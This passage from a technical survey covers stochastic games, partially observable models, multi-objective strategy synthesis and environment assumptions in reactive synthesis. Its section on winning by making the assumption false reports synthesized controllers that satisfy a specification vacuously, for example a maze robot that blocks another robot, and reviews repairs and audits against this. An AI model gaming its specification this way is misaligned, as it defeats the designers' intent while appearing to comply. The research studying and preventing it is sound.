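Recent work also looks for POMDPs whose observations make them easier to analyze. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) studies models in which each visited state has a positive probability of being announced to the agent. Each announcement reduces the agent's belief to a single state. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) reports that the questions in the table above about reaching a goal and about parity objectives are all decidable for revealing POMDPs.

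Fijalkow and colleagues study posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which an agent that knows the true state can always work out the next one from its move and its observation. The Tiger problem is in this class when each episode ends with the choice of a door. For any POMDP in the class, a solver can approximate the probability of reaching the goal to any precision.

### Searching over beliefs in discounted games

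Solvers can bound the value from above and below when the agent sees only part of the state, the environment sees all of it, and rewards are discounted. Here a belief $b$ gives each state $s$ a probability $b(s)$.

Fix a strategy $\sigma$ for the agent, and let $w_\sigma(s)$ be the payoff it guarantees when the play starts in $s$. The environment sees the true state and can choose its best response for each one separately, so the guarantee from $b$ is a weighted average. The value at $b$ is the best that any strategy can do:

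$$V(b)=\max_\sigma\ \sum_s b(s)\,w_\sigma(s).$$

Each strategy gives a straight line or plane, and $V$ is their maximum (which may be a limit if there are infinitely many strategies), so it is convex. With the two doors and no discounting, let $b$ be the probability that the left door is correct. Opening the left door guarantees $b$ and opening the right door guarantees $1-b$, so $V(b)=\max(b,1-b)$. An environment that picks the door minimizes $V$ by choosing $b=1/2$, which gives the value of 1/2 found at the start.

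Heuristic search value iteration uses the convexity of $V$ to bound it from below and above. The lower bound at each belief is the highest of the lines found so far. The upper bound comes from a set of points on or above $V$. Because $V$ is convex, the straight line between two such points never falls below it. For the two doors, exact values of 1/2 at $b=1/2$ and 1 at $b=1$ give an upper bound of 3/4 at $b=3/4$, which is also the true value.

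The solver plays forward from the initial belief towards beliefs where the two bounds are far apart. In *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019), the solver sets up a one-round game at each belief it reaches. The agent chooses probabilities for its moves, the environment chooses probabilities for its moves in each state, and the current bounds estimate the value of later play. Solving this game by linear programming tightens both bounds at that belief. The solver repeats the process from the initial belief until the bounds there are close enough.

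An agent in a POMDP can update its belief with Bayes' rule. In a game, the update also depends on how likely the environment was to make each move, which the agent doesn't know. The solver assumes that the environment plays the strategy from the solver's solution of the one-round game. If the real environment plays differently, the agent's belief may be wrong, but a guarantee based on $w_\sigma$ still holds, because it covers every environment strategy from every state.

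The method goes back to pursuit games, in which the pursuers cannot see the evader but the evader sees everything. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) presents the first algorithm for the discounted version. Its strategies depend on the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader, so the pursuers don't have to remember the whole history.

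A discount factor near 1 is a bigger problem when the agent cannot see the whole state than in games with full information. With rewards between 0 and 1 and the payoff scaled by $1-\lambda$, limiting the error to 0.01 requires looking 459 moves ahead when $\lambda=0.99$ and 4,603 when $\lambda=0.999$. If each move has two possible observations, there are $2^{459}$ observation histories of length 459, so the search is useful only if it can ignore almost all of them.

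*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) extends the search to games where the environment's available moves may depend on the true state, while the agent's may depend only on what it knows. The paper acknowledges that its worst-case error bound is loose for discount factors near 1, and it uses $\lambda=0.999$ with a fixed number of steps.

### Unknown probabilities as hidden choices

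Games of this kind also arise from the tests in the previous section. Suppose a tester finds that a move succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The modeller can let the environment respond with one of two moves, one giving a success probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. By randomising between them, the environment can produce any probability in between.

Latha and colleagues prove that such robust POMDPs are equivalent to partial-observation games in which the players alternate, provided that the uncertainty about each state and move is independent of the uncertainty about the others. The translation preserves the distribution of the payoff up to a constant factor, so it works for measures of risk such as the average of the worst 5% of results. Each step becomes two, so a discount factor of 0.81 becomes 0.9. If the agent sees the state, the result is an ordinary turn-based game,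 and finding its value is as hard as solving a simple stochastic game.

The translation lets the environment pick a new probability at every step, although a real unknown probability may stay fixed. The guarantee still holds but can be far too pessimistic. In the game with the sticking door, alternating wins with probability 1 because the right door never changes. If the environment could choose again before every try, the same agent would guarantee a winning probability of 0. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) studies agents that do not know which of several possible models they face, and connects this problem to games in which only the agent has a partial view.

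### Agents that see through a neural network

*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) models an agent that perceives the world through a neural network. For example, a robot may pass a camera image to a network that outputs "pedestrian crossing" or "road clear". In the model, the world has continuous states, the network maps each state to one of finitely many outputs, and the environment observes the full state.

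The networks are ReLU classifiers, which are piecewise linear, so each report corresponds to a set of states made up of finitely many flat-sided regions. The solver computes these regions and how moves carry states between them, and stores its bounds for each region. Because beliefs are distributions over a continuous space, the solver has to integrate over them, and each one-round game is harder to solve than in the finite case. The method has been applied to a vehicle that meets a pedestrian and to a pursuit game.

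The model treats the network as fixed, including its mistakes. If the network outputs "road clear" for some positions where a pedestrian is about to step out, those positions remain in the agent's belief after that output, and the agent's strategy has to allow for them. A follow-up, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), uses the same kind of search to choose the agent's moves during play, so the agent doesn't need a complete strategy in advance.

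## What happens when the agent must meet several objectives at once?

An operator may want a delivery robot to reach its goal with probability at least 0.8 and to avoid damage with probability at least 0.95. This requirement is conjunctive, meaning that one strategy must meet both bounds against every environment. Each state then has a set of achievable pairs $(p,q)$ instead of a single value. A pair is achievable if one strategy guarantees reaching the goal with probability at least $p$ and avoiding damage with probability at least $q$. The Pareto set is the outer edge of the set of achievable pairs, where neither number can rise unless the other falls.

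Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least 0.8 and avoid damage with probability at least 0.95. It can take a fast road, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and avoids damage with probability 0.8. It can also take a slow road, which reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and never causes damage. Each road meets only one of the bounds. If the robot takes the fast road with probability $x$ and the slow road otherwise, it reaches the goal with probability $0.5+0.4x$ and avoids damage with probability $1-0.2x$. The first bound requires $x\ge 0.75$ and the second requires $x\le 0.25$, so no strategy meets both.

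If the operator lowers the first bound to 0.6, $x=0.25$ meets both bounds exactly. Neither road alone meets both, so the robot has to randomise. Randomising never raised the agent's guarantee when it had a single goal to reach.

A play that satisfies one objective may fail the other, so a robot that meets both bounds might arrive undamaged with probability only 0.75. An operator who cares about undamaged arrivals should treat damage as failure, which gives an ordinary simple stochastic game.

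### Who commits first

When the agent has several objectives, the order in which the players commit to their strategies can matter. Suppose the agent must reach each of two rooms, A and B, with probability at least 1/2. It can go straight to A or enter a hall, where the environment either sends it to B or flips a fair coin to decide between A and B.

If the environment commits to a strategy first, the agent can always reach each room with probability exactly 1/2. When the environment picks B with probability $y$, the agent does this by going straight to A with probability $y/(1+y)$. It therefore goes straight to A half the time against an environment that always picks B, and always enters the hall against one that always uses the coin.

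If the agent commits first, it fails. Let $x$ be its probability of going straight to A. If $x=0$, the environment sends it to B every time, and it never reaches A. If $x>0$, the environment uses the coin, and the agent reaches B with probability $(1-x)/2$, which is less than 1/2. The highest probability the agent can guarantee for both rooms is 1/3, which it gets by choosing $x=1/3$.

Chen, Forejt and colleagues (2013) note in *On Stochastic Games with Multiple Objectives* that this can happen with only two objectives, and that an optimal strategy may not exist. In the hall game, the agent cannot meet the requirement, but no single environment strategy defeats every agent, as one would in a game with one goal.

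### Iterating on sets

Chen and colleagues approximate the achievable set with a version of value iteration that stores a set of pairs at each state instead of a number. For two targets that end the play, it works like this:

1. Give the first target every pair up to $(1,0)$, the second every pair up to $(0,1)$, and every other state only $(0,0)$.
2. At a chance state, average the successors' sets. Take one pair from each successor, weight it by the probability of moving there and add the results, for every possible choice of pairs.
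3. At an environment state, keep only the pairs that all successors have in common.
4. At an agent state, combine the successors' sets and add all the pairs that lie between them, because the agent can randomise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. After $k$ rounds, each set contains exactly the pairs that the agent can achieve within $k$ moves.

In the hall game, the coin's set contains every pair with both numbers at most 1/2. The hall's set contains only the pairs that are in both the coin's set and room B's set. These are the pairs $(0,q)$ with $q\le 1/2$. The start's set contains these pairs, room A's pairs and all weighted averages of them, which together form a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac12)$. The pair $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ is on the triangle's edge and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is outside it. To add avoiding damage as an objective, the solver can give each damaged play a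 reward of −1.

For a stopping game with $|S|$ states, $n$ objectives and rewards of at most $r_{\max}$ per state, the sets are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones after

$$|S|+\left\lceil |S|\,\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/(nM))}{\ln(1-\delta)}\right\rceil\ \text{rounds},\qquad \delta=p_{\min}^{|S|},\quad M=\frac{|S|\,r_{\max}}{\delta},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest transition probability. For ten states, fair coins, two targets and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 149,000 rounds.

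The sets can also become more complicated as the iteration continues. Brenguier and Forejt (2016), in *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games*, give a game in which the edge of the set has $n-1$ corners after $n$ rounds, although the true edge has only two corners.

### Why the agent may need infinite memory

Even in a stopping game, the agent may need to remember how many rounds it has played. Chen and colleagues prove this with a game that always ends in one of three rooms, and the agent must reach each with probability at least 1/3. The probabilities add up to 1, so each must be exactly 1/3.

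In odd rounds, a fair coin decides who moves. If the agent moves, it either goes to room 1 or enters a lottery that leads to room 2 with probability 1/4 and to room 3 with probability 3/4. If the environment moves, it either lets the game continue or stops it. Stopping sends the token to room 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise lets the agent choose between rooms 2 and 3. Even rounds are the same with rooms 1 and 2 swapped, except that the lottery leads to each of its two rooms with probability 1/2.

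Because the environment can stop the game at any round, the running total for the relevant room must be right every time. In round 1, the agent must go to room 1 with probability exactly 1/3. The lottery then gives room 2 less than its share, so in round 2 the agent must go to room 2 with probability 2/3. This leaves room 1 short, so the agent must make up the difference in round 3. The required probabilities are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 5/6, 5/6, 11/12 and so on, rising towards 1, and no agent with finite memory can produce them all.

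Chen and colleagues also use such probabilities to store numbers, representing a counter value $c$ as $2/(3\cdot2^c)$. The agent must then imitate a computer program with two counters, and it can meet the requirement exactly when the program never stops. No algorithm can decide whether such a program stops, so none can decide whether a deterministic agent can meet a conjunctive requirement. The proof does not cover agents that randomise, and Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) still describe that case as open in *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*.

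A solver can turn the Pareto sets into a strategy that updates its memory at random. At the start of the hall game, the agent's target is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, which is one third of $(1,0)$ plus two thirds of $(0,\tfrac12)$. The agent therefore goes to room A with probability 1/3 and otherwise enters the hall, remembering $(0,\tfrac12)$ as its new target. *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2013) constructs such strategies from Pareto sets for stopping games, where the requirements combine temporal logic with total rewards. Chen and colleagues implemented the method in PRISM-games and applied it to autonomous driving in a city. *Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games with Multiple Long-Run Objectives* (Basset, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2015) extended the tool to requirements on several long-run averages.

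### When the question is decidable

Brenguier and Forejt prove that in a stopping game with two total rewards, the Pareto set has finitely many corners. An algorithm can therefore try one corner per state, then two, then three, until some choice of corners solves the set equations. These equations have only one solution in a stopping game, so the first one found is correct. The theorem doesn't bound the number of corners, but it makes the two-objective question decidable for total rewards in stopping games and for discounted rewards in all stochastic games. The proof uses slopes of a curve in the plane, and they show that its lemmas do not simply carry over to three objectives.

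If the order of commitment does not matter, an algorithm can compute the Pareto set in exponential time for any number of rewards. It solves one MDP for each positional environment strategy and keeps the combinations that are achievable in all of them. In a stopping game, it can then test the assumption about commitment order by checking the set equations. In the hall game, the result wrongly includes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and the check fails.

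*Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that approximates the Pareto set for any number of targets in any game, including games that can go on forever. The algorithm computes sets that enclose the true one from inside and outside, so the gap between them bounds the error whenever it stops. As with single values, loops keep the outer sets too large, and the solver has to deflate those sets.

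Several objectives make the game harder because the environment's best move depends on the trade-off the agent wants. Suppose the environment can send the agent to an exit that guarantees $(0.5,0.9)$ or to one that guarantees $(0.9,0.5)$. If the agent needs the first target more, the environment picks the first exit, and otherwise the second. The solver divides the possible ratios between the targets into finitely many regions, so that the environment's ranking of its moves stays the same within each region, and deflates each region separately. Ashok and colleagues give no bound on the number of rounds. The bound for a single target relies on a smallest probability in the play, but an agent with infinite memory may use ever smaller probabilities.

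### Probability 1 and positive probability

The problem is better understood when each condition requires either probability 1 or any probability above 0. If the agent has a strategy for each objective that achieves it with positive probability, choosing one of these strategies at random at the start gives every objective a positive probability. When several targets must each be reached with probability 1, a solver can add to the state a record of which targets the token has visited, but the game then grows exponentially with the number of targets.

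The problem is hard even without chance states. It can be solved in polynomial time with one target set but is PSPACE-complete with several (*Generalised Reachability Games Revisited*, 2025). The players can take turns choosing truth values for the variables in a logical formula, with the token passing through one state for each choice. If each clause becomes a target set containing its literals, the agent visits every set exactly when the chosen values make the formula true. *Generalised Reachability Games* shows that the problem stays PSPACE-complete when each set has at most three states. If each target is a single state, deciding whether the agent can visit all of them is tractable, but maximising the number it visits is coNP-hard.

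Graf and colleagues settle most of the remaining cases for reaching targets and avoiding bad states. NEXPTIME in the table is the class of questions whose certificates may be exponentially long.

| Requirement | Does one player always have a winning strategy? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| All of several conditions, each with probability 1 or above 0 | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| At least one of several such conditions | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
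| "And" and "or" combined, all with probability 1 | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| "And" and "or" combined, all with probability above 0 | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| "And" and "or" combined, both kinds of probability | No | NEXPTIME-hard, not known to be decidable |

The last row matters for designers who want the agent to keep a promise only if the environment keeps its own, because such conditions use both "and" and "or". Chen and colleagues show that if a condition consists only of bounds on total rewards joined by "or", a positional strategy is enough and the question is NP-complete. *Stochastic Games with Disjunctions of Multiple Objectives* (Winkler and Weininger, 2021) gives an iterative method for approximating the achievable thresholds when the agent must guarantee at least one of several reachability or safety objectives.

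### Ranking the objectives

Ranking the objectives is an alternative that requires less computation. Under a lexicographic objective, the agent first maximises the probability of meeting the most important objective. Among the strategies that do so, it then maximises the probability of meeting the second, and so on. The robot takes the slow road if avoiding damage comes first and the fast road if reaching the goal comes first.

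Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* that it does not matter which player commits to a strategy first in these games, and that both players have optimal strategies that use no randomness. For a fixed number of objectives, the threshold question is in NP and coNP, as it is for one objective. When the number of objectives is not fixed, the question is PSPACE-hard and lies in both NEXPTIME and coNEXPTIME.

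Their algorithm solves the game for the most important objective, deletes every move that is not optimal for it, and repeats this for the next objective. Deleting moves is not enough in the gate game if failing on the safe route damages the agent and reaching the goal ranks above avoiding damage. Walking back and forth between the start and the gate uses only moves that are optimal for the goal and never causes damage, so a solver that only deleted moves would make the agent walk forever without reaching the goal. The algorithm therefore also requires the agent to reach, with probability 1, a state where the goal has been reached or can no longer be reached. Among the ways of doing this, it picks the one that best avoids damage.

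If the play continues after reaching a target, the solver needs a separate copy of the game for each set of objectives already met or violated. With $n$ objectives there are at most $2^n-1$ copies, and the agent may need that many memory states. For a fixed $n$, the number of single-objective games to solve is also fixed, so Soleymani and Farina's quasi-polynomial algorithm can be used here too.

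Ranking ignores how much the agent gives up on lower-ranked objectives. If a third road reached the goal with probability 0.99 and avoided damage with probability 0.999, an agent that ranks avoiding damage first would still take the slow road, which reaches the goal only half the time. With thresholds, the operator can accept a small risk of damage, but the computation is much harder.

### Energy and parity

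Combining two different parity objectives makes it coNP-complete to decide whether the agent can win, but combining an energy objective with a parity objective is not known to be harder than either alone if the agent must win with probability 1. For this combination, Mayr and colleagues show that it is in NP and coNP to decide whether a given starting energy is enough, whether some amount is enough, and whether a given amount is the smallest that is enough.

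The proof treats the two strategies from the earlier gambling game as separate objectives. Gambling meets the parity objective and keeps the energy from falling without limit. Asking for help either meets the parity objective with only limited dips in energy or raises the energy as high as the agent needs.

For probabilities below 1, the exact threshold question may be much harder. Dantam and Mayr (2023) note in *Approximating the Value of Energy-Parity Objectives in Simple Stochastic Games* that it is at least as hard as the positivity problem. This problem asks whether every term of a sequence is positive when each term is a fixed combination of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. Whether the positivity problem is decidable has been open for decades.

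Dantam and Mayr show that the value can still be approximated, because the exact energy hardly matters once it is high. In the gambling game, an agent with $n$ units ever drops to 2 with probability $(1/2)^{n-2}$, which is about one in a thousand for 12 units. Their algorithm finds a level above which extra energy changes the value by at most $\varepsilon$, records the energy up to that level in the state, and solves the resulting parity game. Near-optimal strategies therefore need only finite memory. The level can be doubly exponential in the size of the game, and the algorithm needs nondeterministic doubly exponential time even if the rewards are written in unary.

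## What must be assumed about the environment when no strategy is good enough?

If an operator needs the agent in the gate game to succeed with probability 0.7, no strategy is good enough, because the environment can keep any agent's probability of success to at most 1/2. The operator can lower the target, change the system or assume that the environment will not play its best strategy against the agent. If the operator assumes that the environment will not send the agent back forever, the value rises to 3/4.

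### Building a controller from a specification

Most of the work on such assumptions comes from reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a temporal-logic specification. The controller reads inputs and produces outputs step by step, forever, and must satisfy the specification whatever inputs the environment sends. The games between controller and environment usually have no chance states, so the controller must win with certainty. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, credits Rosner with requiring, in 1988, that a controller withstand even adversarial environments.

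A specification is realizable if some controller meets it against every environment, and unrealizable otherwise. Pnueli gives two reasons why a specification may be unrealizable. Its requirements may contradict each other, or they may require the controller to know the future, for example if a lamp must light up exactly one step before somebody presses a button.

Synthesis amounts to solving a parity game without chance states, and in such a game one of the players can always force a win. An unrealizable specification therefore has a counterstrategy, an environment strategy that makes every controller violate it. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example from hardware design. The controller must answer every request with a grant in some later step, but must not grant in the step right after a cancel signal or another grant. The counterstrategy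 is to send a request in the first step and cancel in every step, so that the controller is never allowed to answer.

Deciding whether a specification is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. Pnueli attributes one exponential to translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic. No method can avoid all of this growth, because some specifications have no correct program of less than doubly exponential size, as *Synthesis of Trigger Properties* notes.

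Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, avoid both exponentials by restricting specifications to a form called GR(1):

$$(\mathsf{GF}\,p_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathsf{GF}\,p_m)\ \to\ (\mathsf{GF}\,q_1\wedge\dots\wedge\mathsf{GF}\,q_n).$$

Here $\mathsf{GF}\,p$ means that $p$ is true infinitely often, the $p_i$ are assumptions about the environment, and the $q_j$ are guarantees the controller must give. On a game with $N$ states, their algorithm takes on the order of $mnN^2$ steps, each of which finds all states that can lead into a given set. With three assumptions, four guarantees and 1,000 states, that is about 12 million steps. The user can add further requirements as small deterministic automata, but $N$ is then the product of their sizes and can still be exponential. Bloem and his co-authors used the method to synthesize an industrial bus arbiter, the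 circuit that decides which device may use a shared connection.

Large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a new way to look for controllers. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) claims that they outperform dedicated synthesis tools. Nobody has to trust their output, because a model checker can test a finished controller in time linear in its size and at most exponential in the length of the formula. With $m$ guarantees, *Natural Synthesis* splits the test into $m$ independent ones, each checking whether the assumptions together imply one guarantee. If the reasoning model claims that the specification is unrealizable and offers a counterstrategy, there is one test for each assumption.

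### One assumption in the gate game

*Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2021) studies stochastic games in which the environment must play fairly. A strategy for the environment is fair if, with probability 1, a play that visits one of the environment's states infinitely often also visits each of that state's successors infinitely often. For example, a fair environment that controls a gate may close it a million times in a row, but it cannot close it on every visit if the agent keeps returning forever.

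| Agent's strategy | Guaranteed against every environment | Guaranteed against every fair environment |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always the gate | 0 | 3/4 |
| Gate up to three times, then the safe route | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Against a fair environment, an agent that always walks to the gate eventually gets through and then succeeds with probability 3/4. No agent can guarantee more, because an environment that opens the gate on the first visit is also fair. An agent that tries only three times gains nothing from the fairness assumption, because a fair environment can answer the first three tries in any way. Always walking to the gate is the only strategy in the table with a better guarantee under the assumption, and it guarantees nothing if the assumption is false.

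Castro and colleagues consider games that end with probability 1 whenever the environment is fair. They prove that the value of such a game is the greatest solution of the optimality equations and that both players have positional optimal strategies. In the gate game the greatest solution is 3/4, where value iteration from above gets stuck. That answer is wrong for an arbitrary environment but correct if the environment is fair. A solver can check in polynomial time whether a game ends against every fair environment by making the environment choose uniformly at random and testing whether the resulting MDP always ends.

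Fairness does not help in every game. If each trip back from the gate destroys the agent with probability 1/100, the probability of visiting the gate infinitely often is 0. An environment that never opens the gate therefore counts as fair, and the value stays at 1/2. In that game the operator needs an assumption with a deadline.

### Finding an assumption

An assumption is sufficient if the specification "assumption implies guarantee" is realizable. In the hardware example, assuming that the environment never cancels is sufficient, but a controller built on that assumption would ignore the cancel signal. Assuming infinitely many steps without a cancel is also sufficient, but it restricts the environment even when nobody has made a request. A better assumption is that every request is followed by a later step without a cancel.

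The assumption becomes too weak if the step without a cancel may be the step of the request itself. The environment can then satisfy it by sending a request without a cancel, and cancel in every later step. If the controller grants at the first opportunity, the environment sends a second request in the same step as the grant and starts cancelling in the next. The controller cannot grant twice in a row, and the cancels block it after that, so it never answers the second request.

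There may be no weakest sufficient assumption. Suppose a controller must either keep a lamp on until signal A arrives or keep it off until signal B arrives. Assuming that A will arrive is sufficient, and so is assuming that B will arrive. Assuming only that at least one of them will arrive is not sufficient, because the controller must set the lamp on or off before either signal arrives.

Chatterjee and colleagues compute an assumption from the game graph in two steps:

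1. They find the states from which the two players could meet the specification if they cooperated, and forbid every environment move that leaves this set.
2. They look for a set of fair moves. If the play visits a state with a fair move infinitely often, the environment must make that move infinitely often.

Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, but an algorithm can find a set from which no single move can be dropped. It starts with all the environment's moves as fair and removes them one by one as long as the controller can still win. To test a set, it turns every state with a fair move into a chance state, where each fair move has a positive probability and the environment sometimes gets to choose among its other moves. The controller wins this new game with probability 1 exactly when it wins the original game against every environment that makes each fair move infinitely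 often if given infinitely many chances. The exact probabilities don't matter, because a move with any fixed positive probability occurs infinitely often in infinitely many tries, with probability 1.

*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) disputes the claim that the first step always has a unique minimal set of moves to forbid. It also proves that a specification can have infinitely many optimal assumptions.

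Other methods mine assumptions from counterstrategies. The solver computes a counterstrategy and generates several short assumptions, each of which rules it out. It adds one to the specification and repeats this until the specification is realizable. In the hardware example, the counterstrategy cancels forever, and "infinitely often there is no cancel" rules it out. An engineer can read and judge such an assumption. By contrast, the two-step algorithm produces an automaton for the same specification that Chatterjee and colleagues could not express as a temporal-logic formula. However, the number of possible assumptions is enormous, and the first sufficient one the search finds may forbid far more than necessary.

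*Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (Anand, Mallik and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by requiring an assumption to be implementable and permissive as well as sufficient. An implementable assumption is one the environment can satisfy from every state, whatever the controller does. A permissive assumption excludes no play in which the controller succeeds.

Suppose a robot patrols past two gates, either of which leads to a yard that it must enter again and again. Treating the opening of the first gate as a fair move is sufficient, but it rules out an environment that only ever opens the second gate, which would suit the robot just as well. Anand and colleagues instead use a live group, which requires the environment to open at least one of the gates infinitely often if the robot passes them infinitely often. Their assumptions combine live groups with moves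 that the environment must never make and moves that it may make only finitely often. For a parity game with $n$ states, they compute such an assumption in time proportional to $n^4$. Finding the smallest assumption is NP-hard, but they do not look for the smallest one.

Permissiveness matters most when the environment is another component that still has to be built, because the assumption then becomes a requirement on that component. An unnecessarily strict requirement may conflict with the component's own task.

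### Winning by making the assumption false

A controller can satisfy "assumption implies guarantee" by making the assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, then keeps the promise by injuring one.

One example is a controller that must grant every request in the next step, under the assumption that the environment keeps sending requests but never repeats one before a grant. If the controller never grants anything, the environment breaks the assumption whether it sends a second request or stops sending them, so the controller meets its specification by doing nothing.

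In the gate game, suppose the operator assumes that whenever the agent tries the gate, the environment will open it then or on a later visit. The agent can try once and, if the environment sends it back, take the safe route. The gate then never opens, so the assumption is false. Because the specification requires success only when the assumption holds, the agent meets it even in the half of all plays in which it fails. The fairness assumption avoids this flaw because it requires nothing of the environment once the agent stops returning to the gate.

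Real tools produce such controllers. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a six-cell maze in which a robot must keep visiting two opposite corners. A second robot plays the environment and is assumed to keep visiting the other two corners. Both must use the same narrow passage in the middle. The synthesis tool slugs returned a strategy in which the first robot waits until the second has left its corner, then moves into that corner and stays there forever. If the second robot does not leave at once, the first parks in the passage instead. Either way, the second robot can no longer satisfy the assumption, so the first no longer has to visit its own corners.

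There are several repairs:

- **Stricter rules for safety guarantees.** GR(1) synthesis requires the controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions. As Bloem and colleagues show, this rules out the controller that never grants. But if the specification only asks for a grant eventually, the trick works again, because the controller has not yet broken any promise when the environment breaks its own.
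- **Assumptions that the environment can always keep.** A solver can swap the roles of the players and check whether the environment has a strategy that satisfies the assumption against every controller. This is the idea behind implementable assumptions. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, and it would reject the assumption in the maze, since one robot can always block the other.
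- **Controllers that leave the environment a way out.** Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption but require that, at every point of every play, the environment can still go on to satisfy it. In the maze this produces the sensible strategy, in which the robots take turns in the passage. The worst-case cost is still quadratic in the size of the game, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

Rewording a GR(1) specification cannot replace the last repair. A single play in which the second robot never reaches its corner is not enough to determine whether the first robot blocked it or it chose not to go. The solver has to look at all the ways the play could have continued.

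*Realizability Is Not Enough* (September 2026) proposes auditing synthesized robot controllers to check whether they can make the assumptions about their environment impossible to satisfy. The audit solves a smaller game derived from the specification. If the controller can win that game from a state that the environment can reach, then some legal course of events lets it make the assumptions unsatisfiable.

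### Strategies that assume nothing

Best-effort synthesis always returns a controller, even for an unrealizable specification, where standard synthesis returns none. It assumes nothing about the environment beyond which moves are possible. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, start from the idea that an agent that cannot force success should at least not rule it out. They state goals in a temporal logic for finite plays.

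*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) spells out what a best-effort strategy does at every point of the play:

- If the agent can now force the goal, the strategy forces it.
- If the agent can reach the goal only with the environment's help, the strategy reaches it for at least one way in which the environment might behave.
- If the goal is out of reach, the strategy makes any legal move.

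Suppose the gate is the only way to the goal and the agent may also give up. The agent cannot force the goal, but a best-effort strategy never gives up and walks through the gate once it opens. If the agent can force the goal from the beginning, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. Finding a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the goal, the same as ordinary synthesis. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) concludes from its experiments that returning a best-effort strategy when no winning strategy exists is feasible in practice.

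A best-effort strategy guarantees nothing against a hostile environment. It may also take a route that needs the environment to cooperate twenty times in a row when another route needs it to cooperate only once. An operator who needs a success probability of 0.7 still has to make an assumption about how the environment behaves.

### Who has to justify an assumption

The solver proves only that the guarantee follows from the assumption. Whoever relies on the guarantee needs separate evidence that the assumption is true where the system will run.

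*Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) shows how a plausible assumption can fail. The developers assumed that when the forklift turned, its distance sensor would read "clear". They found nothing wrong when they inspected the synthesized controller, but on the real floor the forklift turned in a corner, faced another wall and stopped. A weaker assumption, that turning would eventually lead to a clear reading, was still too strong. The forklift turned once and then waited for the obstacle to disappear. GR(1) could not express the assumption the developers wanted.

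If the environment is another component, its builder can take on the assumption as a requirement and prove that the component meets it. Assumptions about physical surroundings and human operators need evidence, and Bloem and colleagues advise scepticism about them. If the environment is a real opponent, past behaviour is no evidence of fairness, because the opponent gains by breaking the assumption as soon as the agent depends on it.

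### Watching an assumption at run time

A monitor can detect a broken safety assumption at the step where it breaks, but it can never detect a broken liveness assumption, as Bloem and colleagues point out, because the event that should eventually happen may still be to come. Even after a thousand closed gates, the environment may still be fair.

A monitor can detect when an assumption with a deadline, such as "the gate opens by the tenth visit", is broken, because it can count the visits. The designer must also specify what happens after an alarm. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a controller synthesized from "assumption implies guarantee" has already met its specification and may stop serving planes altogether. They cite a method by Ehlers and Topcu that tolerates up to $k$ broken safety assumptions if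 the system has enough time to recover between violations.

In the gate game, the agent can try the gate ten times and take the safe route if the gate is still closed. This strategy guarantees 3/4 if the deadline assumption is true and 1/2 if it is false. Taking the safe route at once also guarantees 1/2, so relying on the assumption does not lower the guarantee. If each trip back destroys the agent with probability 1/100, the same strategy guarantees $0.99^9\times\tfrac34\approx0.69$ if the assumption is true, but only $0.99^{10}\times\tfrac12\approx0.45$ if it is false, which is worse than taking the safe route at once.

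## Can a trained agent be certified against every adversary?

Training gives an agent a strategy but no guarantee of how well it will do against every adversary. Once the strategy is fixed, only the environment's choices and chance remain, so the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). A verifier can then compute the guarantee exactly if the agent and its environment have few enough states. For larger agents, researchers usually train an attacker and measure how much damage it does. This can prove that an agent is weak, but a failed attack does not prove that it is safe.

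### The worst case of a fixed agent

The best response to a fixed agent is the environment strategy that minimizes the agent's success rate. That minimum rate is the agent's guarantee, and its exploitability is the value of the game minus the guarantee. If the agent's moves depend only on the current state, the linear program for MDPs finds the guarantee in time polynomial in the number of states, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding the best agent.

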